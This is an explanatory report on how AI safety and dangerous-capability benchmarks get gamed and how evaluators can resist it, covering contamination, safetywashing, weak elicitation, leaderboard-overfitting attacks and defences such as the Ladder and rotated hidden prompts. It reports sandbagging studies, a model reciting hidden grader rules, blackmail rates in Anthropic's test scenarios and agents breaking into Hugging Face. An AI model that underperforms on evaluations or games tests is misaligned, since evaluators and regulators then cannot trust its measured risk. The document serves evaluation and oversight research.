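The researchers also trained the model to give users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas, a task that doesn't much resemble the test. This lowered the test score just as far with a small fraction of the data, and the resulting model did best in the audit. Two models with almost the same score on the published test could therefore behave very differently elsewhere.

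This is stronger evidence than a comparison of old and new prompts, because the models started out identical and the researchers knew exactly what each was trained on. Anthropic also had little reason to invent the result, which reflects badly on one of its products. The company had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios of this kind before release. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations unlike its training, the model misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

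### Models that recite the test

Sometimes a model's output shows that it has memorized a test. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four base models (models that have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants) a test question and let them keep writing after the answer. Some continued with the next questions in the test, in order, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8k and 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, including a typo in HumanEval ("examble" for "example"). The researchers counted an item only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options and the reference answer.

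Marking every recited item wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first of the four models to last, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The new score is too low as an estimate of ability. It gives ERNIE 17% on the arithmetic problems in GSM8k, but a model can memorise a problem and also be able to solve it. The original score is probably too high.

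None of the 20 benchmarks measures safety, and seeing the test in advance would help a model differently on a safeguard test. Each question on an arithmetic test has a different answer, so a model gains a lot from having seen the exact questions. On a safeguard test, the right response to every harmful prompt is some form of refusal. A model only has to recognise which prompts call for one, so learning the style of the prompts may help nearly as much as learning the exact prompts.

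This matters for the choice of defence. *Benchmark Contamination*, by Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), sorts leaks by which precautions they get past:

| Type | What reaches the model | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test items, in any wording | Keeping the items secret |
| Derivative | The documents the items came from | Tracking sources, or asking questions that combine several |
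| Temporal | How an event turned out | Asking about events still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | The general pattern of the items | Rewriting items in ways that shouldn't affect the answer |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | Isolating the test and reviewing transcripts |

Keeping a test set secret prevents only direct leaks of its prompts. A model that has learned what harmful prompts in public benchmarks look like will also get inflated scores on secret prompts in the same style.

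The scheme is useful for thinking about leaks but hard to apply consistently. When two outsiders used it to code 29 documents, their median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Angulo and colleagues also point out that prior exposure counts as contamination only if it lets a model score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. For some dangerous-capability tests, memorisation is part of the danger, because a model that has memorised a published toxin recipe can still pass it on.

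### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of a few dozen models a single capability score based on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their capability ranking.

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general capabilities. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore truthfully report better safety scores by training a larger model, without doing any new safety work.

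Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They criticise Google DeepMind for citing BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety measure. Half of BBQ asks questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype, and scores on that half did not rise with capability. In the other half, the text contains the answer, so the questions mostly test reading, and scores had a 77% correlation with capability.

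The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model is right with probability *p* and always states a confidence of *c*. A common measure, the Brier score, is then on average

$$(p - c)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

and lower is better. The first term measures calibration, while the second just shrinks as a model better than chance becomes more accurate. A model that is right 60% of the time and says so is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.24. One that is right 95% of the time but claims only 85% is less well calibrated, yet scores a much better 0.06. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 20%.

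Safetywashing isn't always gaming. If a larger model repeats fewer misconceptions, it is more truthful, and users benefit. But it is misleading to present that improvement as progress on problems that greater capability won't solve by itself.

By contrast, tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) had negative correlations, between −28% and −43%. Later results fit this pattern. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, Llama 3 8B, a small and old model, matched Gemini 2.5 Flash and did far better than Mistral Large. In Young's study, the smaller guards from Google and Meta beat the same company's larger ones.

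Ren and colleagues recommend that safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that designers look for safety properties that correlate weakly with it. This makes safetywashing harder, but it doesn't stop developers from tuning a model to the test. Training could change the behaviour measured in Anthropic's blackmail scenarios without making the model more capable, yet it lowered the score much more than it reduced misbehaviour in general.

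### Telling intent from accident

A score gap alone is very weak evidence that a developer tuned to a test on purpose. Suppose a large gap would appear in 60% of cases where the developer did so and in 50% of cases where it was careless. Finding a large gap would then multiply the odds of deliberate tuning by only 60/50, or 1.2.

Reciting the test is better evidence that a model has seen it, but not that the developer meant it to. ERNIE wrote out questions in their original order, which suggests that its training data included the test file. Someone may have added the file deliberately, or software that collects text from the web may have picked it up. Qin and colleagues also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, referred to rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden grading code. In one music task, it listed the exact vocal ranges that the grader would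 check, though the instructions never mentioned them. Those ranges are of little use outside the test, a bit like Tencent's list of file names. But Tencent's programmers must have written their list, whereas a model can learn a rule without anyone intending it to.

Internal records could settle the question. They might show who added a dataset, whether that person knew it resembled a test, whether anyone turned off a filter, and what staff knew when they published the score. Outsiders rarely see these records. They could find the copied puzzles in Olmo 3's training data because its developers had published the data, and they know how Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic disclosed it.

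## How could a developer make a dangerous capability look small?

It is much easier to get a low score on a dangerous-capability test than a high one, and a high score can be expensive for the developer.

In August 2026, OpenAI tested an upcoming model, Astra, and found that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its own safety rules. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High",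 one level down. A lower score on the hacking tests would have let it avoid many of these restrictions.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A model that breaks into a test network without cheating has shown that it can, but one that fails may still have the ability. The tester may have written a poor prompt, stopped too early or left the refusals on. A test therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do, and better elicitation raises that bound. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that on some tasks for AI agents, the choice of elicitation changed results much more than the choice of model version.

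To say that a model is not dangerous, developers need an upper bound on its risk. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk. A model's failure on a test supports such a bound only if the tester is assumed to have brought out nearly everything an attacker could.

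*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a model's behaviour alone can never establish an upper bound on its capability unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can give exactly the answers that a weaker one would. This is an argument about what models could do, and doesn't show that any particular model does it.

### One attempt or ten

Suppose Finch, the invented chatbot from earlier, solves a hacking task in 20% of single attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

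$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

Larkspur, Finch's developer, could truthfully report either figure. If its safety rules set the danger threshold at 50% but don't fix the number of attempts, Larkspur can decide whether Finch counts as dangerous by choosing that number.

The 89% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed, and the 20% is the relevant figure for one whose first failure sets off an alarm. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that tests of the most advanced models should look for the best case, because an ability that appears only in favourable conditions may soon be widespread.

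A tester can't simply calculate the ten-attempt figure from an average over many tasks, because some failures aren't bad luck. If Finch solves half the tasks 40% of the time and can't do the other half at all, its average is still 20%, but ten attempts at each task will solve only about half of them:

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.6^{10}) \approx 50\%$$

Testers have to run the extra attempts to find out.

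Even ten failures in a row aren't very reassuring. A model that succeeds on 26% of tries has about a 5% chance of failing all ten, so the tester can only just rule out a success rate that high by the usual statistical standard. An attacker with ten tries at the same model would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### A longer attempt

A tester can also let each attempt run longer. Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and evaluators usually cap how many a model can use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's "time horizon" on hacking tasks, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

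A human expert would need about 20 hours to break into one of AISI's simulated company networks. No model AISI tested managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Anyone who tested those models with a smaller budget would have correctly reported that every model failed.

AISI recommends publishing scores at several token budgets, since a score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound. Extra tokens don't always help, and on a healthcare benchmark every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. But newer models tend to gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so a developer that keeps the same token cap could understate each new model's capability by more than the last.

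### Who controls the settings

A developer that tests its own model controls the whole test. When an outside evaluator tests a model kept on the developer's computers, the two share control roughly as follows.

| Setting | How it can lower the score | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and supporting software | The model lacks something it needs for the task | Mostly the evaluator, but the developer may keep its best software private |
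| Attempts and tokens | The test ends before the model succeeds | The evaluator, within its budget, its deadline and any usage limits |
| Length of access | The evaluator can't repair or repeat a failed test | The developer |
| Refusals and filters | The model declines the task, or a filter blocks it | The developer |
| Checkpoint | The tested version is weaker than the released one | The developer |
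| Extra training | The evaluator can't bring out abilities that prompts don't reach | The developer, by allowing or forbidding it |

This paragraph draws mainly on *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, whose examples of current practice are largely from 2025. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a week or less. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. But the model may change during a longer evaluation, leaving the evaluator with results for an early checkpoint.

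Evaluators can sometimes test a model with its refusals turned off. In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards for the test. The same test might have found much less with the safeguards on.

A developer that wanted a low score could bring it down considerably just by being unhelpful, without lying about any of these settings.

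### Holding scores down on purpose

*An Introduction to AI Sandbagging*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation" and notes that the strategy can come from the developer or the model. In its example, a fictional company learns from private tests that its model is extremely good at political persuasion. The company knows which persuasion test the regulator uses, so it trains the model to do badly on it. The model passes, and political parties then use it to sway voters on a large scale.

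The post compares making a dangerous capability look small to what Volkswagen did when it fitted millions of diesel cars with devices that cut emissions only during official tests. On the road, the cars could emit up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. An AI developer has the same motive as a car maker, since both need a low test result to sell their product.

Accidents don't count as sandbagging under this definition, and the post admits that it may be hard to prove what a developer believed. But holding a score down is technically possible. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by van der Weij and others, which showed that models could adjust their performance to resemble weaker systems.

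Taylor and colleagues, who work at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators would notice that a model had been trained to underperform. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. It found one, missed the other and wrongly flagged the three other models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it still classified only two of the five correctly.

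This test involved one team and five models built from the same base model, so it doesn't show how often evaluators would fail in general. But as Taylor and colleagues say, the setup is closer to a dishonest developer than to a model that sandbags of its own accord.

### Extra training by the evaluator

The second team did badly at identifying the underperforming models, but extra training on a single correct worked example of the test task restored full performance in all of them. Training on other tasks didn't work, so an evaluator would need a correct example of the task being tested, which is harder to get for making a nerve agent than for a multiple-choice exam.

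The training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that the developer hid anything. The developer can reply that the evaluator taught the model something new. This often doesn't matter for deciding how dangerous the model is, because if a little training produces the ability, anyone who can train the model can get it. The sandbagging post quotes a version of Anthropic's safety policy that set the limit for such training at less than 1% of the cost of the original training.

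Extra training may also work less well outside the experiment. Taylor and colleagues built their models to underperform, and they warn that full performance could be harder to restore in models that underperform deliberately without being built to.

### Access levels for evaluators

An evaluator can do its own elicitation only if the developer lets it. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) asks for access to a model before and after the developer adds safety measures. Uuk cites METR's statement that its 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". The draft EU regulation would let the European Commission make developers switch off logging that could track an evaluation, so they couldn't watch the test and adjust the model.

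The EU Code asks for "appropriate" access without saying what that is. *Expanding External Access* proposes three levels:

- At level 1, evaluators can question the model and read its reasoning. They also get checkpoints and versions without refusals, can turn filters off, and have at least 20 business days.
- Level 2 adds training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model selects its words, and the probabilities behind each choice. The developer also describes its internal test methods in detail.
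- Level 3 adds full access to the model's internal workings, the developer's complete internal test reports and more than 20 business days.

Level 1 would deal with a developer that leaves refusals on or gives testers only three days. It probably wouldn't be enough against one that trained its model to fail, because the method that worked for Taylor and colleagues requires at least level 2. *Expanding External Access* describes level 2 as "clearly within reach" for leading companies today, though letting outsiders train a model creates security risks, such as leaks of ways to bypass its safeguards.

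The proposal suggests that level 1 might suit minor updates and models that pose little risk. But if a developer hides a model's abilities, the model will appear low-risk and will therefore get the test least likely to reveal them.

### Comparing the score with trends and later results

Evaluators can also check whether a model scores lower than the trend in earlier models would suggest. This needs no special access, but it works only if the trend is reasonably stable, and for hacking it hasn't been. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

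Say a developer's last model had a horizon of 2 hours, and its next one comes out six months later. The slower trend predicts 3.4 hours and the faster one predicts 4.8. A measured horizon of 3.4 hours would match the slower trend and be about 30% below the faster one, so a developer could hide a fair amount of capability without attracting attention, though a horizon of half an hour would look odd on either trend.

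The comparison also has to use the same token budget throughout, since AISI found the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A drop on a single task means little, because newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

After release, far more people can try the model, and for much longer. If they soon find an ability that the developer's tests missed, those tests were inadequate, although people may have used techniques that nobody knew at the time. Filters can also hide the ability from ordinary users, so the EU Code has good reason to call for outside monitoring after release to include versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

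### Is there a documented case?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an AI developer deliberately weakening a model for a dangerous-capability test. The sandbagging post uses invented companies, and Taylor and colleagues built their own models. This is only mildly reassuring, because people looking for rigged models had great trouble finding them.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence of honesty, since the company itself announced a result that went against its interests. But a low score would have been hard to believe at the time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* discusses the Astra finding alongside the recent incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had a reason to report a high score, because it hoped to offer Astra to people who defend computer systems,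 and they would want a model that is good at hacking.

Weak elicitation usually has a more ordinary explanation than an attempt to mislead. Large budgets cost money, and AISI notes that an evaluator who sets the budget too high risks paying for tokens that reveal nothing new. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". AISI doesn't sell the models and had no obvious reason to make them look safer, yet it has itself used a cap of 2.5 million tokens and simple supporting software, knowing that both understate what models can do. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate their time horizons.

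A developer can also lower a score by accident, for example by trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but leaving that knowledge recoverable. If the removal works, the low score is correct.

Cost is the easiest of these explanations to check, if the developer publishes its token budgets. If a company allowed 50 million tokens per task for the coding scores it advertises, cost would be a weak reason for allowing only 2 million on the hacking test.

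## Do hidden and constantly renewed tests stop tuning?

If developers can tune to published questions, evaluators could hide the questions and keep replacing them. A developer can't train on the exact test until it sees the questions. But it can learn a little about them from every score, and it can see them in full if the evaluator sends them to the developer's servers. Researchers have a well-developed theory of the leak through scores, but it seems to do little damage in practice and is probably a smaller problem for commercial AI than the leak through servers.

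### How a score leaks information

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises researchers to keep a test set in a "vault" until the end. The usual guarantees about a test score assume that nobody used the test items to choose the system.

Suppose an evaluator has *n* hidden items, drawn at random from all the items it might have used, and tests *k* systems that the developers fixed in advance. A system's score on these items will differ somewhat from its true score, meaning its average over all possible items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a standard limit on the chance that any of the *k* scores is off by more than ε:

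$$P(\text{some error} > \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to *d* and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − *d*, every error is at most

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/d)}{2n}}$$

AILuminate, the safety benchmark from MLCommons, has 1,000 hidden prompts for each type of hazard. With *n* = 1,000 and *d* = 0.05, the error is at most 4.3 percentage points for one system and 7.3 points for a thousand systems. With all 12,000 hidden prompts, the limits are 1.2 and 2.1 points. Testing many systems adds little error because *k* is inside a logarithm. (The formula covers the worst case, and errors are usually much smaller for systems that rarely fail.)

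The formula no longer applies once a developer uses one score to design its next submission. If Larkspur, the invented developer, adds a filter to its chatbot Finch and the score improves by half a point, the filter may work well in general or may just suit these 1,000 prompts. Larkspur keeps it either way, and after a few hundred such decisions, Finch may fit the hidden prompts much better than other prompts.

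### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Blum and Hardt show how bad this can get with an attack that requires no skill at the task. Imagine a contest with a hidden yes-or-no answer for each of *n* items, in which the organiser reports the share that each entry gets right. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Submit *k* lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

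Each kept list matches slightly more than half of the hidden answers by luck, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The error grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). With 1,000 items and 1,000 random lists, the final entry should score about 71%, although its true accuracy on new items is 50%, an error of 21 points. The limit from the formula for systems fixed in advance was 7 points.

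Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 hidden labels and set aside another 8,000. The leaderboard score became more inflated as submissions increased, while accuracy on the labels set aside stayed at about 50%.

This exact attack is useless on a test made up entirely of harmful prompts, because the developer already knows the right response is to refuse. The attack is more relevant to a test that mixes harmful and harmless prompts. But Larkspur could do something similar on either kind of test by trying many filter settings and keeping those that raise the score.

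### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is to give the developer less information. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works like this for a test where a lower violation rate is better:

1. The evaluator chooses a margin, say 1 percentage point.
2. The developer submits a system, and the evaluator scores it privately.
3. If the new rate beats the best published rate by more than the margin, the evaluator publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
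4. Otherwise the evaluator just repeats the old rate.

Suppose Finch's first version has a violation rate of 8.0%, which the evaluator publishes. The second version's rate is 7.4%, but the evaluator gives Larkspur the same 8% figure, so Larkspur can't tell whether its changes helped slightly, did nothing or made things worse. The third version's rate is 6.8%, and the evaluator publishes 7%.

The guessing attack mostly fails against the Ladder because few random lists beat the previous best by enough to produce any new information. Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows at most in proportion to

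$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

With 1,000 items, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies this by about 1.1, while √(*k*/*n*) increases tenfold.

They also built a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin with a statistical test, and tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a contest about photo quality. Its rankings were nearly the same as the official ones, so it would have done honest contestants very little harm.

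One weakness of the Ladder as a safety test is that a developer could enter under several names and combine what it learns. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

The Ladder's other, more basic weakness is that it keeps showing a developer's best result even when a later version does worse. If Finch's fourth version has a violation rate of 12%, the Ladder will still show 7%. This is fine for a contest, which only needs each team's best result, but a customer needs to know about the version on sale. An evaluator could use the Ladder for feedback during development, then score the released version on previously unused prompts.

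### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take a different approach, which needs two sets of data. The developer has full access to a training set. The evaluator keeps the other set, the holdout, and answers questions about it with an algorithm called Thresholdout:

1. The developer asks for a system's score.
2. The algorithm compares the system's scores on the two sets.
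3. If they differ by less than a threshold (4 points in the paper's experiment), the algorithm returns the training score.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

It also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can't find its exact value. A developer whose scores are about as good on the holdout learns almost nothing new, because it could calculate the training score itself. The developer gets new information only when it has overfitted, and the budget limits how often that can happen.

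Dwork and colleagues tested this on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could truly predict the labels more than half the time. They then built a classifier from 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets. It scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout. When the holdout was accessed only through Thresholdout, the same procedure no longer overfitted to it.

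The formal guarantee is strong but hard to use. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the developer doesn't overfit too often. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the holdout can handle grows only with the square of its size. For small test sets, the constants matter more than these growth rates. To guarantee answers within 10 points for 1,000 questions, with 95% confidence and an overfitting budget of one, the published theorem needs about 1.7 million hidden items. Dwork and colleagues' experiment worked with much looser settings, but the guarantee didn't cover them.

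### Why contests show so little overfitting

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined how much overfitting occurred in practice in 120 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictor. Kaggle divides the hidden answers into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. The division is usually random, so a large gap between the two scores suggests that contestants have overfitted to the public part.

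Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of overfitting. Even among the best entries, any overfitting typically raised accuracy by less than 1%. The contests with unusually large gaps mostly had tiny test sets or data that wasn't split at random. In one contest on brain recordings, for example, the organisers split the data by person.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10, which at first looks like severe overfitting.

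But the ranking of the models barely changed, and the newest models tended to lose slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues also recovered nearly the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest new images. The new tests were a bit harder, despite the care that went into matching them to the old ones.

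In the position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), people who run contests say they were "deeply surprised" by these findings.

One explanation, which Blum and Hardt had already suggested, is that people may use the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best, which is in effect what the Ladder does. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another explanation, that the models are alike. A thousand models that make nearly the same mistakes give a developer far fewer chances to score well by luck than a thousand unrelated ones.

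Automated tuning looks a little worse. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined runs in which software searched for the best settings by repeatedly testing them on a validation set. About 40% of the runs showed at least some overtuning.

### Does this carry over to commercial safety tests?

Hidden and constantly renewed tests only partly stop tuning, mainly because AI developers have different incentives from Kaggle contestants. A contestant who overfits to the public score gains nothing, because the private score decides the prize. A developer that overfits to a hidden safety test gets a better published grade, and there may never be a second test to expose it. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that substantial overfitting is unlikely to occur "naturally" in ordinary work, but that is weak evidence about a company that is trying to overfit.

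An effect of less than 1% can also matter more on a safety test than for a classifier that is right 80% of the time, where it is trivial. Suppose the reference system for AILuminate has a violation rate of 4%, so that a "Very Good" grade requires 2% or less. If Finch's true rate is 2.5%, it needs only half a percentage point of luck or tuning to get a "Very Good".

The Kaggle and ImageNet studies also measured only what people gain from reusing a test. They don't cover a developer that trains on thousands of prompts in the same style as the hidden ones. That training can raise the developer's score on the hidden test without any feedback from it.

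Safety evaluators, however, can allow far fewer attempts than Kaggle does. The busiest of the Kaggle contests scored on accuracy had 35,247 submissions, with only 696 items in the public part of the test set. A developer that gets one or two official runs per model can learn very little from the scores.

### How AILuminate limits what developers learn

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons built the benchmark. Three suppliers wrote the prompts under contracts that banned them from selling the same prompts to anyone else. MLCommons then drew the practice set and the hidden official set at random from the same pool. It originally put only a tenth of the practice set online and provided the rest on request, but it now describes the whole set as public.

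The random draw should make the two sets equally hard, whereas the comparisons of old and new prompts described earlier had trouble separating tuning from difficulty. If a system's violation rate is about 5%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.6 points between the sets, so a system that did 3 points better on the practice set would look very suspicious. But the lack of a gap wouldn't rule out tuning, since training on the practice prompts could improve both scores by similar amounts.

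MLCommons also keeps its grading models secret. A developer that had them could build them into its own product, block every answer they would mark as a violation, and get a perfect score even if the product wasn't perfectly safe. Developers can't run the official test on demand, and those caught gaming it may face a permanent ban. The licence for the practice prompts forbids training on them, but when version 1.0 came out, MLCommons had not adopted signed agreements in which developers promised not to do so.

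The five broad grades also limit what a developer can learn. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft test of resistance to jailbreaks, "Good" covers violation rates from 7.7% to 23.1%, so a developer could cut its rate by more than half and get the same grade.

The earlier formula can quantify this, using an argument from Dwork and colleagues. If feedback can take only a few values, it can lead a developer to only a few possible next systems, and the number of possible systems replaces *k*. Ten rounds that each return one of five grades have 5¹⁰ possible histories, or about 10 million. With 12,000 prompts, the error in the next score is at most 2.9 points. If the developer learned the exact number of violations each time, the limit would be 6.4 points.

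But MLCommons also gives a separate grade for each of the 12 hazards. With 13 grades per round, the limit after ten rounds rises to 9.4 points, so in the worst case the detailed grades reveal more than an exact total would. Ghosh and colleagues have a good reason to publish them, since a school and a bank worry about different hazards. Still, the extra information they reveal is a reason to keep the number of rounds small.

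### Replacing the questions

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, suggests keeping several test sets and turning each one into a validation set after a round of competition. Developers can then practise on the old set, and the next round uses items that nobody has had feedback on. Antivirus labs get new test items almost for free because criminals keep writing malware, but AI evaluators usually have to pay people to write new prompts.

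MLCommons has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official test, and it plans to compare how systems do on new and old prompts. Suppose it replaces 3,000 of the 12,000 prompts, and Finch's violation rate is about 5%. A gap of more than about 0.9 percentage points between the violation rates on new and old prompts would then be hard to attribute to chance. If the new prompts came from the same suppliers under the same instructions, the gap would also be hard to attribute to a difference in difficulty.

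Renewing a test's prompts makes it harder to compare results over time. If Finch's violation rate rises from 8% to 16% after the evaluator changes the prompts, Finch may have become less safe, or the new prompts may be harder. AILuminate's relative grades help distinguish the two, because the reference system is tested on the same prompts. If the reference system's rate also doubles, from 10% to 20%, Finch's relative performance hasn't changed.

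This only partly solves the problem. Suppose Larkspur had tuned Finch to the old prompts, and Finch's rate on the new ones is 28%. Finch has gone from better than the reference to clearly worse, but its grade is "Good" both times, because 0.8 and 1.4 times the reference rate are in the same band. Coarse grades withhold useful details from customers as well as developers. MLCommons also expects the reference system to improve over the years, so a "Good" in 2028 may be harder to get than one in 2025. An evaluator could avoid this by keeping one old model unchanged and running it on every new set.

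Tuning a model to a familiar style of question can still raise its score when the questions are new, so an evaluator should also use altered versions of test items, as Angulo and colleagues recommend. For example, a safety evaluator might phrase the same harmful request as a poem, a business email and a question from a worried parent.

### Live attackers

Red-teaming is harder to tune for than a hidden or constantly renewed test. Red-teamers can write each prompt after seeing how the system answered the last one, so the developer can't train the system on those prompts in advance.

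Refining attack prompts over several rounds can make a large difference to the results. Ghosh and colleagues report a study by PRISM Eval, a company that builds automated attacks, in which the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. AILuminate's standard test uses single prompts written in advance, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert attacker would get a substantially higher violation rate.

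The draft jailbreak test is a step in this direction, since it applies known attack techniques to harmful requests. Of 39 systems, 35 got a lower grade under attack than on plain prompts, and six of those fell by two grades. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises the AILuminate results in the same way, with good ratings in normal use and weaker safety under attack for every model tested. This isn't evidence of tuning, because the attacks make the test harder for everybody. It does show that a good grade on plain prompts tells a buyer little about how a system resists a determined attacker. (Buyers can't use the jailbreak results to choose a product anyway, because MLCommons withheld the systems' names.)

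Live attacks make systems harder to compare. PRISM Eval found that techniques that worked on one system were often much less effective against another, so a good attacker will ask each system different questions. The violation rate then depends on the attacker's skill and patience as well as on the system. Instead of violation rates, PRISM Eval wants to measure how quickly its attacks improve against each system, which seems more promising for comparing defences.

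A human team could similarly report how many hours it needed to find each flaw, but two teams might still differ a lot, so live red-teaming works better as a check on a benchmark grade than as a replacement for it. If Finch gets "Very Good" on the hidden prompts and a competent team breaks it in twenty minutes, the grade was misleading customers.

### Nobody else can check the questions

Outsiders can't find the bad prompts in a hidden test. Readers of Young's study could object to its doubtful question about social engineering because they could see it. On a hidden test, a prompt like that could lower a careful developer's grade without anyone outside knowing why.

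*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government institutes), recommends keeping questions or answers private and inspecting test items by hand where possible. An evaluator that borrows another organization's private benchmark can't follow both recommendations unless the owner lets it see the items.

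AILuminate's practice set comes from the same pool as its hidden set, so anyone who reads a few hundred practice prompts will get a fair idea of how good the hidden ones are. An evaluator could also publish each hidden set after retiring it, so that outsiders could check old grades, though not current ones.

The secret grading models are harder for outsiders to check. According to Ghosh and colleagues, errors by these models are the largest known source of uncertainty in the scores, and the error band can span more than one grade. MLCommons has people check a sample of the grading, but outsiders have to trust that the sample was good enough. They also have to trust the owner of a private test not to show the questions to a favoured developer.

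### The developer's servers receive the prompts

Evaluators can download a model with open weights and run it on their own computers, so the developer never sees the test. Most leading commercial models run only on the developer's servers or those of its partners. To test one of these, evaluators normally have to send it the prompts, and the developer could keep a copy.

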